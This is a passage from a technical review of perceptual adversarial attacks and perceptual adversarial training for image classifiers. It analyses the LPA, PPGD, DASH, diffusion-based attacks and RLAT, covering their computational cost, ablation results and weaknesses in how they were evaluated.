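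LPA adds a little random noise to the original image, sets λ to 0.01 and takes T gradient steps. If the result is outside the bound, it multiplies λ by ten. It runs five such rounds, so λ can rise from 0.01 to 100. In the published pseudocode, each round starts from the image the previous round produced. The search can therefore go well outside the bound to find a misclassified image, then move back while trying to keep it misclassified. PPGD cannot do this because it projects after every step.

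The step size also has to be set in LPIPS. At step t, LPA aims to move a distance

$$\eta_t=\varepsilon\cdot 0.1^{\,t/T},$$

which shrinks from roughly ε at the start to ε/10 at the end. The direction is the gradient of the whole penalized objective, scaled to length 1. To find how far to go, the attack makes a trial move of length h = 0.1 in that direction, measures the LPIPS distance it produces, and divides by h to get a rate m. The actual step has length η_t/m. If the trial move changes LPIPS by 0.02, for instance, m is 0.2, and a step of 0.5 in LPIPS requires a pixel change with an L2 length of 2.5. The rule assumes that the distance grows in proportion to the step, which is only roughly true over so long a move.

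LPA never solves the matrix equation, so in the two-pixel example its first step would be the plain one, which achieves less than half the optimal gain. It is still the much stronger of the two attacks. If the final image is outside the bound even at the highest λ, a single projection brings it back inside. Fast-LPA, the version used for training, skips the rounds and this projection.

### What the attacks cost

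For testing, Laidlaw and colleagues run PPGD and LPA for 40 steps each and the other attacks for 200, because each perceptual step takes so much computation. A PPGD step requires one gradient of the loss, six matrix products for the conjugate gradient method, one measurement of the step's length and a projection. An LPA step requires only one gradient of the objective and one trial move, but LPA runs five rounds of 40 steps.

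The table shows the number of passes per image, assuming PPGD has to project after every step, LPA has to project at the end, and Newton's method needs three corrections.

| Attack | Network that sets the bound | Bisection: forward | Bisection: backward | Newton: forward | Newton: backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGD | The classifier itself | 760 | 280 | 480 | 400 |
| PPGD | AlexNet | 800 | 280 | 520 | 400 |
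| LPA | The classifier itself | 412 | 200 | 405 | 203 |
| LPA | AlexNet | 612 | 400 | 605 | 403 |

The forward-pass counts for bisection match the paper's formulas. The backward-pass counts are lower than the formulas imply. The largest gap is for PPGD, where the formulas give 720 and 800. Those totals also count the projection's passes as backward passes, but bisection only measures distances and needs no gradients.

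Ordinary PGD with 200 steps takes 200 forward and 200 backward passes. With Newton's method and an AlexNet-based LPIPS bound, PPGD takes around 920 passes in total and LPA around 1,010, roughly two and a half times as many as PGD. LPA is probably slower than PPGD in practice, because it runs 200 forward and 200 backward passes through the ResNet-50 classifier. PPGD runs only 40 of each through the classifier, and the rest go through the much smaller AlexNet.

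### Strength and its dependence on settings

Laidlaw and colleagues compared each attack's success rate with how visible its changes were to Mechanical Turk workers. At the medium bounds, the L2 attack fooled its target classifier on 59.0% of images, and workers saw a difference in 12% of image pairs. PPGD succeeded on 68.6%, with 9% of pairs visibly different. LPA succeeded on 76.5% at the small bound of 0.25, with 14% visibly different, and on 98.4% at 0.5, with 27% visibly different. The StAdv and JPEG attacks succeeded on 34.7% and 25.2%, with 17% and 16% visibly different. Each attack faced a classifier trained against it, so these figures also reflect how well each kind of training works, but LPA's lead over the pixel, warping and JPEG attacks is still large.

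A "perceptual attack at 0.5" can still mean very different things. Laidlaw and colleagues attacked one PAT-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100 in eight ways, with these results:

| Attack | Network that sets the bound | ε | Accuracy with bisection | Accuracy with Newton's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGD | The classifier itself | 0.25 | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| PPGD | AlexNet | 0.5 | 45.2% | 28.7% |
| LPA | The classifier itself | 0.25 | 39.6% | 53.8% |
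| LPA | AlexNet | 0.5 | 4.2% | 2.4% |

Under LPA with Newton's method, the same model keeps 53.8% accuracy when its own activations set the bound and 2.4% when AlexNet's do. The bounds of 0.25 and 0.5 are only roughly equivalent, but a mismatch between them is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since PPGD with bisection does about equally well under both. It seems to matter more that an attack bounded by AlexNet can change the classifier's activations without changing AlexNet's, which LPA exploits better than PPGD.

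The projection method also matters. Newton's method makes the AlexNet-bounded attacks stronger and the self-bounded ones weaker, by as much as 14 points for LPA. Laidlaw and colleagues don't explain this. One possible reason is that a self-bounded projection works on the same activations that the classifier uses for its prediction, so reducing the distance quickly also undoes the misclassification. The distance and the prediction are less closely tied when AlexNet is used to measure the distance.

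The paper's appendix contradicts itself about which projection the published results used, naming bisection as the method used throughout in one place and Newton's method in another. It was probably Newton's method. In the main ImageNet-100 results, the self-bounded PAT model keeps 2.4% accuracy under LPA and 29.2% under PPGD, close to the 2.4% and 28.7% in the Newton column and far from bisection's 45.2% for PPGD. The commands that Laidlaw and colleagues published for their CIFAR-10 tests also select Newton's method.

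Liang and colleagues ran an independent check with PWCF, their attack method built on a general-purpose solver for constrained optimization. The solver estimates curvature from successive gradients and chooses each step length by testing whether the step makes progress. They cap the margin loss at 0.01, just above the point of misclassification, because the solver would otherwise keep raising the loss when it should be bringing the image back within the bound. They tested PWCF on an AlexNet-bounded PAT model for ImageNet-100 at ε = 0.5 and counted an attack as successful only if the final image was within the bound.

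With the margin loss, PWCF fooled the model on every image, LPA on 97.0% and PPGD on 38.5%. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the rates fell to 93.6%, 80.5% and 25.5%. The 97.0% for LPA is close to the 98.4% that Laidlaw and colleagues found when they ran it on their AlexNet-bounded model. For PPGD they found 68.9%, so Liang and colleagues' version was evidently much weaker, probably because of different settings. A model's robustness to PPGD alone may therefore just reflect a badly tuned attack. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a benchmark for robustness against several kinds of attack, guards against this by counting an image as correct only if the model withstands both PPGD and LPA.

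*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses the same solver to find the smallest LPIPS distance needed to fool the model. On each of 85 ImageNet-100 images, that distance was far below 0.5, and the paper concludes that 0.5 is too large to be a reasonable bound. This conclusion doesn't follow, because the measurement shows only that the model is not robust at 0.5. The 27% of LPA pairs that workers called different are better evidence, since whether 0.5 is too large depends on what people can see at that distance.

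### Perceptual closeness as a penalty: DASH

PPGD and LPA work with any distance that has a usable gradient, not only LPIPS. Ghazanfari and colleagues reran both with their R-LPIPS, a version of LPIPS trained to resist adversarial changes. Earlier, in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, Hameed and György (2021) limited their own attacks by SSIM and broke leading adversarially trained classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

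Most later attacks drop the hard bound. They either include visual similarity as one term in an objective or rely on an image generator to preserve it, and report the average LPIPS distance afterwards. *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach, combining ten standard attacks, including PGD and CW. Each attack alters the same image, and DASH takes a pixel-by-pixel weighted average of the results. This average goes through a second stage and then a third, which repeat the process with their own weights. At every stage, the average can also include the unaltered input to that stage.

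The attacker learns the weights by gradient descent on

$$1.3\,f_y(x_a)+\big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x_a)\big),$$

where x_a is the altered image and f_y is the classifier's confidence in the true class. Minimizing the sum lowers that confidence while keeping the image similar to the original. After 100 rounds of training, the weights are fixed and the attack can use them on new images. They even carry over to other models and datasets with little loss. SSIM is the similarity term, although Nafi and colleagues report that other perceptual metrics give comparable results.

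They tested DASH on seven adversarially trained models from RobustBench, both alone and behind four further defenses that clean up an image before classifying it, such as JPEG compression. These are the results for the CIFAR-10 model that resisted the attacks best:

| Attack | Success against the model alone | Average success, with and without cleaning | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 97.3% | 74.8% | 0.0206 |
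| AutoAttack | 73.2% | 65.7% | 0.0264 |
| DiffAttack | 73.6% | 73.4% | 0.0369 |
| AdvAD | 61.3% | 57.0% | 0.0269 |
| DiffPGD | 53.2% | 52.7% | 0.0165 |
| DASH | 97.6% | 97.2% | 0.0132 |

DiffAttack and DiffPGD use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. AdvAD treats the attack as a diffusion process but does not use a trained diffusion model. In this comparison, DASH has a higher success rate and lower LPIPS distances than all three, and it takes 3 seconds per image, compared with 16 for DiffAttack. On the four CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, its average success rate ranges from 97.0% to 99.8%, and on CIFAR-100 its LPIPS distances are between 0.013 and 0.014.

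Against the models alone, however, a carefully tuned CW does just as well as DASH, succeeding on at least 97% of images for all seven. DASH does better when a defense cleans the image first. Nafi and colleagues argue convincingly that this is because CW stops lowering the true class's confidence once the classifier is wrong, so a slight cleaning can restore the right answer, while DASH keeps lowering it.

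They also say that chaining stages helps the search escape poor solutions. On one CIFAR-100 model, going from one stage to two raised average success from 51.9% to 99.5%, but it also more than quadrupled the LPIPS distance, from 0.0027 to 0.0115. Each stage applies the base attacks afresh to an image that the previous stage has already altered, so a second stage also allows a larger total change. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from this larger change and how much from a better search.

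### Comparing attacks that have no common bound

In *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a fairer way to compare the image quality of transfer attacks, which an attacker builds on one model and uses against another. They vary the L∞ bound and compare attacks at the same success rate. The stronger attacks then score better on almost every measure of image quality, since they can reach that rate with a smaller change. Comparing attacks at a fixed bound can suggest that success requires lower visual quality, because the more successful attacks look worse there.

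Their own contribution, which can be added to existing attacks, is a penalty on the largest pixel change. At an L∞ bound of 16/255, it lowers LPIPS distances by 17% on average while preserving or improving success. They report several quality measures because, in their view, no single one captures what people notice. The DASH table gives a single pair of success rate and distance for each attack, and both values vary between attacks. DASH is clearly ahead where it leads on both, but the other attacks are harder to rank. DiffPGD, for example, has a lower success rate than DiffAttack but also less than half its LPIPS distance.

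LPIPS values like DASH's 0.0132 probably use the squared, weighted form of the metric, which is not on the same scale as PAT's bound of 0.5. They are also averages, so a few images could have obvious changes even when the average is low.

### Diffusion and other generative attacks

Attacks that use a diffusion model alter the image's latent representation, a compressed code from which the model produces the picture. Attackers hope the generator will turn any change to the code into something natural-looking. *SCOOTER* (2025) describes DiffAttack as optimizing the code directly and using the model's attention maps to preserve the layout. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) reports that a newer attack, APA, stays closer to the originals than ACA, an earlier diffusion attack, on similarity measures that include LPIPS. The paper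 also includes a visual comparison because such measures do not fully capture visual consistency.

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) applies the idea to medical classifiers. Its attack harmed all three classifiers tested more than the standard pixel attacks did, and its images were closer to the originals, with an average LPIPS distance of 0.167 and an SSIM of 0.908. In one case, a classifier predicted emphysema for a scan labeled as showing fluid around the lung. LPIPS is based on everyday photographs and crowd workers' judgments, so a low distance between two X-rays is weak evidence that a radiologist would see no difference.

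DiffAttack, ACA and APA build their images with gradients from a model whose internals the attacker can access, often a substitute for the real target. Two newer attacks query the target instead. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, use only the predicted label. They search in the latent space of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Rebuilding always loses some detail, so they decode the latent code before and after their change and add only the difference between the two images to the original. With 5,000 queries they report LPIPS distances below 0.01, and the attack also defeats adversarially trained models.

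*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the target model's output probabilities to steer the last five of a diffusion model's 20 denoising steps. With at most 720 queries per image, the attack cuts the average accuracy of four adversarially trained ImageNet models from 83.2% to 9.6%. Steering the diffusion model toward the target model's second most probable class takes a few more queries and cuts average accuracy to 5.5%.

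This last variant shows why such results are weak evidence about robustness within an LPIPS bound. Chen and colleagues warn that steering toward another class can add features of that class to the image. They measure quality mainly with FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and doesn't check whether each altered image resembles its original. An attack of this kind can succeed with an image that lies far outside the neural perceptual threat model, or that no longer clearly shows the original object. Testing a PAT classifier against its own threat model still requires an attack that enforces the bound on every image, as LPA and PWCF do.

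## The training loop and what it costs

The attack used in training can enforce the bound less strictly than the one used in testing. An altered image slightly outside the bound would spoil a robustness measurement, but a network can still learn from it if its label is correct. Speed matters more, because training runs the attack on most of the dataset about a hundred times. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train with Fast-LPA, a shortened version of LPA.

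The PAT objective has the same min-max form as ordinary adversarial training, with LPIPS as the distance:

$$\min_{\theta_f}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\tilde x)\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}_{ce}(f(\tilde x),y)\Big].$$

Here θ_f is the weights of the classifier f. The loss L_ce is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the true class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%.

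### One training step

On CIFAR-10, each step uses a batch of 50 images. The classifier first labels the unaltered images. Fast-LPA then attacks only the images that the classifier labeled correctly, and the others stay as they are. The training program computes the cross-entropy on this mixed batch and adjusts the classifier's weights to lower it. Training runs for 100 epochs, or passes through the dataset. On ImageNet-100, the batches contain 128 images and training runs for 90 epochs.

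Fast-LPA uses the margin loss to search for adversarial images, while the weight update uses cross-entropy. Both losses rise as the true class's score falls relative to the others, so an image with a high loss under one usually has a high loss under the other. But the search only roughly approximates the maximum in the formula.

Laidlaw and colleagues attacked only correctly labeled images, a rule from earlier work by Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, because PAT otherwise tended to lower clean accuracy. If robust training makes the network misclassify an unaltered image, the network trains on that image without an attack until it labels it correctly again. The rule also limits attacks early in training. An untrained network labels about one CIFAR-10 image in ten correctly, so the first batches contain about five attacked images. At 82% accuracy, a batch contains about 41.

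### How Fast-LPA works

Like LPA, Fast-LPA maximizes the margin loss minus λ times any LPIPS distance beyond the bound. It takes T = 10 steps during training:

1. Add a little random noise to the original image.
2. At step t, set λ = 10^(t/T) and the step length to η = ε · 0.1^(t/T), measured in LPIPS.
3. Compute the gradient of the penalized objective with respect to the pixels and scale it to length 1.
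4. Use a short trial move, as in LPA, to convert η into a pixel change, and apply it.
5. After T rounds of 2 to 4, return the image without checking its distance.

Fast-LPA replaces LPA's five rounds with a single run in which λ rises to 10, and it omits the projection step. With ε = 0.5, the step length falls from about 0.40 at the first step to 0.05 at the last.

Once the image is outside the bound, moving further out increases the attack's objective only if the margin loss rises by more than λ per unit of LPIPS distance. If the loss near an image rises by 5 per unit of distance, the attack moves outward for the first six steps, while λ is below 5, and turns back at the seventh, when λ reaches 5.01.

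The final image may still be outside the bound. At ε = 0.5, the first six step lengths add up to 1.45 and the last four to 0.29. If the first six steps went straight out and the last four came straight back, the image would end at a distance of about 1.15, more than twice the bound. Real paths bend, so the typical overshoot is probably much smaller, but the possibility makes Fast-LPA unsuitable for testing.

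### What the ablations show

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these choices by changing them and retraining the CIFAR-10 classifier. All the models below are self-bounded, with ε = 0.5 unless the table gives another value.

| Change to the training | Clean | Union | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 21.9% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 2.1% |
| Project the final image | 83.9% | 5.8% | 35.7% | 38.5% | 17.9% | 73.3% | 1.7% |
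| No projection, ε = 0.4 | 84.1% | 4.9% | 31.1% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 67.4% | 3.2% |
| Attack every image | 74.5% | 26.8% | 29.8% | 33.5% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 6.5% |
| Constant step length | 82.7% | 17.2% | 37.5% | 43.3% | 39.7% | 72.1% | 1.1% |
| Constant λ | 85.1% | 8.1% | 33.7% | 35.9% | 27.8% | 71.1% | 1.0% |
| Constant step length and λ | 82.1% | 19.6% | 36.7% | 41.9% | 44.8% | 73.4% | 0.9% |

Adding a projection cut union accuracy from 21.9% to 5.8%. The researchers argue that unprojected images often lie beyond the bound, so without projection the network trains on larger changes than ε suggests. To check this, they trained without projection at ε = 0.4 and got a union accuracy of 4.9%, close to the projected model's. The projected model does 2 to 8 points better on each of the four attacks that make up the union, but a larger effective bound still explains the main effect well.

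If an unprojected bound of 0.4 acts like a projected bound of 0.5, then by the same ratio an unprojected bound of 0.5 acts like a projected bound of roughly 0.63. The attacks in the CIFAR-10 tests have an average distance of 0.88 under a PAT-trained network, which is 76% above the stated training bound of 0.5 but only about 40% above the effective bound of 0.63. PAT can therefore succeed against those attacks with less generalization to larger changes than the stated bound suggests.

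The researchers also left out the projection to save time, but with Newton's method it would add only about seven passes through the network to the 32 that a self-bounded attack takes. The larger effective bound seems to be the more important benefit of leaving it out.

Projection raised accuracy against L∞, L2 and ReColorAdv attacks by 2 to 6 points, but union accuracy fell because StAdv accuracy dropped from 46.4% to 17.9%. Ranking the seven models in the table by StAdv accuracy gives exactly the same order as ranking them by union accuracy. These ablations therefore mostly measure how well each setting protects against the small warps StAdv uses, and a setting with much lower union accuracy may be better against pixel attacks.

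Attacking every image, rather than only those the model classified correctly, raised union accuracy by 4.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points. Accuracy against StAdv rose by about 10 points, while accuracy against the two pixel attacks and ReColorAdv fell slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues kept the restriction for their main models, which is reasonable if clean accuracy matters, but their headline union accuracy is therefore not the highest their method can reach.

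The evidence for the two schedules is weaker. The researchers conclude that PAT works best when λ rises and the step length decays. Holding only λ constant reduces union accuracy from 21.9% to 8.1%. It also raises clean accuracy and lowers accuracy against StAdv, as a smaller ε does, so a constant λ probably keeps the training images closer to the originals. But removing both schedules reduces union accuracy only to 19.6%, and accuracy against L∞, L2 and ReColorAdv is higher than with the full method.

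A difference that small could be chance, since the table has one result per setting and no measure of variation between training runs. The first draft of the paper reports results for what appears to be a separate set of models, whose clean accuracies differ from the published ones by up to 1.7 points. In the draft, removing both schedules lowered StAdv accuracy by 12 points, compared with less than 2 in the published table. Holding λ constant while the step length still decayed lowered it by about 20 points in both. A rising λ clearly helps if the step length decays, but the published results are weak evidence that using both schedules is better than using neither.

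These ablations also raise doubt about whether the test attacks were fully unseen. PAT never trains on StAdv or ReColorAdv, but the researchers judged the training settings by accuracy against those same attacks. Leaving out the projection nearly quadrupled union accuracy. Even if they left it out for speed, the reported results come from a setting that happens to suit these attacks. A stricter test would fix the settings first and then add new attacks.

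### A distance that changes during training

In self-bounded PAT, the set of allowed images changes with the classifier's weights. If the bound is 0.5, an image at distance 0.45 from the original might be at 0.55 after a weight update, and so no longer be allowed.

This creates a possible shortcut, because training can lower the objective by shrinking the set of allowed images as well as by making the classifier more stable on them. For example, one channel in a layer might respond to the object while another switches on or off at the slightest change to any pixel. If later layers ignore the second channel, it doesn't affect the predictions, but it places nearly every altered image far from its original. In the extreme case, only the original remains within the bound and PAT becomes ordinary training.

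The normalization in LPIPS blocks the simplest way for a network to inflate distances without changing its predictions. The network could multiply one layer's activations by ten and divide the next layer's incoming weights by ten. With raw activations, that would make every distance in the first layer ten times as large. LPIPS scales the activations at each location to length 1, so the distances stay the same.

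The usual weight update also gives the network no direct push toward a smaller set. Let x̃\* be the worst allowed image, and let μ be the rate at which the maximum loss rises as ε grows. The full derivative of that maximum with respect to the weights is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{ce}(f_\theta(\tilde x^{*}),y)}{\partial\theta}-\mu\,\frac{\partial d_\theta(x,\tilde x^{*})}{\partial\theta}.$$

Following the second term downhill would increase the measured distance to x̃\* and push it out of the allowed set. Ordinary adversarial training has no such term, because its distance does not depend on the weights. Self-bounded PAT has one, but an update that treats x̃\* as a fixed training image omits the term. Such an update does not follow the gradient of the PAT objective, but omitting the term helps because training is no longer directly pushed to shrink the set, although the set can still change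 as a side effect of learning.

Laidlaw and colleagues defend self-bounded training differently, arguing that even an untrained network's distances track what people notice better than L2 does. The advantage cannot be large, since even the best network's correlation was 0.94, only 0.06 above that of L2. The result also concerns the start of training, before the network could change its own distance.

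The paper's first draft compares trained networks using an earlier perceptual study with 14 attack types. Distances computed with three normally trained networks had correlations of 0.81 to 0.85 with what people noticed. For the self-bounded PAT network, the correlation was 0.62, below SSIM's 0.68 and slightly above L2's 0.58. These results suggest that the distance matches human perception less well as PAT proceeds. They are not comparable with the later 0.94, which comes from a different study.

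Adversarial training in general seems to make a network's activations less useful for predicting what people notice, so the shortcut is probably not the reason for the drop. Networks trained against L∞ and L2 attacks fell to 0.70 and 0.66, and a PAT network trained with AlexNet distances fell to 0.61, although none of the three used its own activations to set the bound.

Attacks that don't depend on the classifier's own distance provide better evidence against the shortcut. A network that had only learned to shrink its allowed set would be about as fragile as a normally trained one, which gets 0% accuracy against StAdv on CIFAR-10. The self-bounded PAT network gets 46.4%, so it must have learned some real stability. It could also have shrunk the set somewhat, which one could measure by tracking the distances between a fixed collection of altered images and their originals throughout training.

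Using a separate, fixed AlexNet avoids the problem, and on CIFAR-10 this version reaches a higher union accuracy, 27.8% against 21.9%. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the bound. The average test attack was only 13% beyond the AlexNet bound of 1, but 76% beyond the self-bounded model's bound. They retrained the AlexNet version with a smaller bound to make the comparison fairer:

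| Network that sets the bound | ε | Clean | Union | L∞ | L2 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 0.5 | 82.4% | 21.9% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
| AlexNet | 0.7 | 80.0% | 16.7% | 35.5% | 41.3% | 33.2% |
| AlexNet | 1.0 | 71.6% | 27.8% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% |

They say that a bound of 0.7 leaves the average test attack about 80% beyond the bound, similar to the self-bounded case, but the correct figure is 61%, since 1.13 divided by 0.7 is 1.61. The AlexNet version therefore had a slightly easier task and still ended with lower clean and union accuracy, so the changing distance did no visible harm on CIFAR-10. As in the ablations, the table shows that a larger bound improves accuracy against StAdv but lowers it on clean images and against pixel attacks.

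On ImageNet-100, the order is reversed: the self-bounded model has a union accuracy of 32.5%, against 25.5% for the AlexNet-bounded model. The size of the bound may explain this too. The released training commands set ε = 0.25 for both versions, although AlexNet distances on this dataset are about twice as large as ResNet-50 distances. If those commands produced the published models, the AlexNet version trained on smaller image changes, which would explain its higher clean accuracy and lower StAdv accuracy.

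### Passes, hours and GPUs

A Fast-LPA step needs a gradient and a trial move. In the self-bounded version, one forward pass gives both the class scores and the activations for the distance, one backward pass gives the gradient, and the trial move takes another forward pass. The attack also needs one forward pass at the start for the original image's activations. Laidlaw and colleagues give these totals for ten steps:

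| Training attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 10 |
| Fast-LPA, bounded by the classifier itself | 21 | 11 |
| Fast-LPA, bounded by AlexNet | 31 | 21 |

The eleventh backward pass looks like a mistake, because the algorithm computes only one gradient per step and the researchers also say that Fast-LPA needs no more backward passes than PGD. Whether or not that pass is counted, the self-bounded attack takes about 1.6 times as many passes as PGD.

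The AlexNet version takes 2.6 times as many passes as PGD, but that ratio overstates the extra computation. Only ten forward and ten backward passes go through the large ResNet-50 classifier, the same as for PGD, and the rest go through the much smaller AlexNet. The AlexNet version could well be faster than the self-bounded version, which runs all its passes through ResNet-50.

Training with any of these attacks takes much more compute than ordinary training, which uses one forward and one backward pass per image at each step. Self-bounded PAT on every image takes 34 passes per image, including the weight update, or 17 times as many. Attacking only the images the model classifies correctly requires an extra forward pass to find them, but at 82% accuracy it lowers the average to about 29 passes, a reduction of around 14%.

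Self-bounded training on CIFAR-10 takes about 12 hours on one Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. On ImageNet-100 it takes about five days on four GPUs, which is about 40 times as much GPU time. ImageNet-100 has only about two and a half times as many training images, but each is 224×224 pixels instead of 32×32.

PAT takes less time than the most direct alternative, training on every attack in the test. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv. Minimizing the average loss over the four attacks, or the largest of the four losses, requires running all of them on each batch. PAT took a quarter of the time, and its self-bounded version had about the same union accuracy as the better of those two methods, 21.9% against 21.4%. Picking one attack at random for each batch avoids the extra computation but gave a union accuracy of only 0.7%.

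Counting passes alone would suggest a smaller saving. Four attacks with as many passes as PGD would take 80 in total, and Fast-LPA takes 32, or 40% of that. StAdv and ReColorAdv also compute their warps and color functions at every step, which probably accounts for some of the difference. The advantage would grow with a longer list of attacks, because the compute PAT needs does not depend on the number of attacks.

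*MultiRobustBench* later used the same procedure. Its team trained three ResNet-18 classifiers per attack to estimate the best accuracy a network can reach against each attack when it trains on that attack alone. For LPIPS attacks, they used PAT with the fast approximation to LPA.

PAT's computing requirements still limit where researchers can use it. Full ImageNet has ten times as many images as ImageNet-100, so training one classifier on four GPUs would take about 50 days at the same speed and number of epochs.

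## Cheaper and more strongly regularized versions

PAT's ten-step attack makes training on full ImageNet very slow, and the trained model is still vulnerable to attacks within the NPTM. The self-bounded CIFAR-10 model keeps only 2.1% accuracy under LPA. Researchers have worked on the two problems separately. Relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT) speeds up training by attacking the network's features instead of the image, while variation regularization adds a penalty that makes the network's outputs vary less across the allowed images.

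### From an image search to a feature search

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, developed RLAT to make classifiers more accurate on noisy, blurred or foggy pictures, where there is no attacker. They start from the PAT objective with a distance that uses a single layer. If φ(x) is that layer's output and h is the rest of the classifier, the prediction is f(x) = h(φ(x)), and the attack has to solve

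$$\max_{\delta}\;\ell\big(h(\phi(x+\delta)),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\rVert_2\le\varepsilon .$$

The difficulty is that the attack controls the pixel change δ, while the bound applies to features that depend on δ in a complicated way. Kireev and colleagues therefore introduce a slack variable, an extra unknown that stands for the change in features:

$$\max_{\delta,\tilde\delta}\;\ell\big(h(\phi(x)+\tilde\delta),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\tilde\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon,\quad\tilde\delta=\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x).$$

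This is still the same problem, but δ now appears only in the last condition, which requires some image to produce the feature change. RLAT drops that condition:

$$\max_{\tilde\delta}\;\ell\big(h(\phi(x)+\tilde\delta),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\tilde\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon .$$

The allowed set is now an ordinary L2 ball around the original features. Projecting onto it only requires shrinking the change in features to length ε, without bisection, Newton steps or a schedule for λ. Kireev and colleagues take one gradient step, scaled to reach the edge of the ball.

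Every image within the original bound corresponds to some feature change in the ball, so the relaxed maximum is at least as high as the original one. A classifier that withstood every change in the ball would therefore also withstand every image within the original bound. RLAT can't guarantee this robustness, because it only approximates the maximum with a single gradient step.

The relaxation also allows feature changes that no image could produce. For example, suppose an image has one pixel of value t, a layer outputs the features a = t and b = 2t, and the loss is 2a − b. Every image then has a loss of 2t − 2t = 0, so changing the pixel cannot raise it. With a feature bound of 0.224, RLAT can still change the features by (0.2, −0.1) and raise the loss by 0.5, so training would correct a weakness that no attacker could exploit.

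Real networks leave a lot of room for such changes. The first layer of a typical CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 turns the 3,072 values of an image into 65,536 activations, so the features of real images occupy only a low-dimensional surface in the activation space.

The derivation also leaves out LPIPS's normalization, so a network could weaken the training attack by making all its activations larger. Kireev and colleagues train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which discourages this.

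### Several layers at once

LPIPS compares several layers, so RLAT attacks several. Write the network as a chain of stages, g₁ to g_L, and let the attack add a change δ̃⁽ˡ⁾ to the input of each stage:

$$\max_{\tilde\delta^{(1)},\ldots,\tilde\delta^{(L)}}\ell\big(g_L(\ldots g_2(g_1(x+\tilde\delta^{(1)})+\tilde\delta^{(2)})\ldots+\tilde\delta^{(L)}),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\tilde\delta^{(l)}\rVert_2\le\varepsilon_l ,$$

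with no change at the stages that the distance leaves out. This is a second relaxation. LPIPS limits the combined change over all layers, so a large change in one leaves less for the others, while RLAT lets every layer reach its own limit at the same time. Changes in early layers also carry forward, so the total change in a deep layer can exceed that layer's bound.

Kireev and colleagues got the best results by attacking the outputs of the first convolutional layer and of the residual blocks, the repeating units of a ResNet. The final version also attacks the image itself. They set the bounds by the rule

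$$\varepsilon_l=\frac{1}{l}\,\frac{d_l}{d_{\text{in}}}\,\varepsilon ,$$

where d_l is the number of values at that point and d_in is the number in the image. They chose it because it worked better than the alternatives they tried, such as equal bounds. For the image itself, the rule gives ε₁ = ε, so RLAT always includes a standard L2 attack on the pixels. If the first convolutional layer counts as l = 2, its bound is about 10.7ε.

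A training step takes four passes through the network. The first forward and backward passes compute the gradients for all the layers, and the second pair updates the weights with the changes applied. Self-bounded PAT takes 34 passes when it attacks every image.

### Speed and LPIPS robustness

The table shows training times for a ResNet-18 on one Nvidia V100 GPU, except for the last ImageNet-100 figure.

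| Training method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.8 hours | 3.9 hours |
| L2 or L∞ adversarial, one step | 1.3 hours | 5.8 hours |
| RLAT | 1.8 hours | 6.2 hours |
| PAT with Fast-LPA | 9.4 hours | 120 hours (ResNet-50, four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs) |

On CIFAR-10, RLAT is about five times as fast as PAT and takes half an hour longer than Lp training. Laidlaw and colleagues reported the 120 hours for ImageNet-100 themselves, so that figure isn't comparable with the others.

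On CIFAR-10, RLAT also has higher accuracy under LPA than L2 training or PAT. The attack measures distance with AlexNet, so the result doesn't depend on the features that RLAT used in training. The attack is called LPA in the main text but Fast-LPA in the appendix, so there is some doubt about which was used. Fast-LPA may overshoot the stated bound, but the comparison is still informative because all the models faced the same attack.

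A bigger limitation is that Kireev and colleagues tuned every model for accuracy on common corruptions, which favors very small training bounds. They tried PAT bounds from 0.005 to 0.08, while Laidlaw and colleagues used 0.5 for their self-bounded CIFAR-10 model. Their tuned PAT model has 93.4% clean accuracy, compared with 82.4% for Laidlaw and colleagues' model, and is probably much less robust. RLAT therefore beats a weak form of PAT, and the experiment doesn't show how RLAT would compare with PAT at its usual bounds.

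The speed advantage might not hold at larger bounds either. One-step adversarial training can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist one-step attacks but remains vulnerable to attacks with many steps. Kireev and colleagues switched to ten steps to prevent this for L∞ bounds of 8/255 and 10/255. They saw no sign of it in RLAT, but they used only small bounds. They also report no results against StAdv or ReColorAdv, so RLAT hasn't been tested for robustness to held-out attacks, which is the main test for PAT.

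### Is a perceptual distance necessary?

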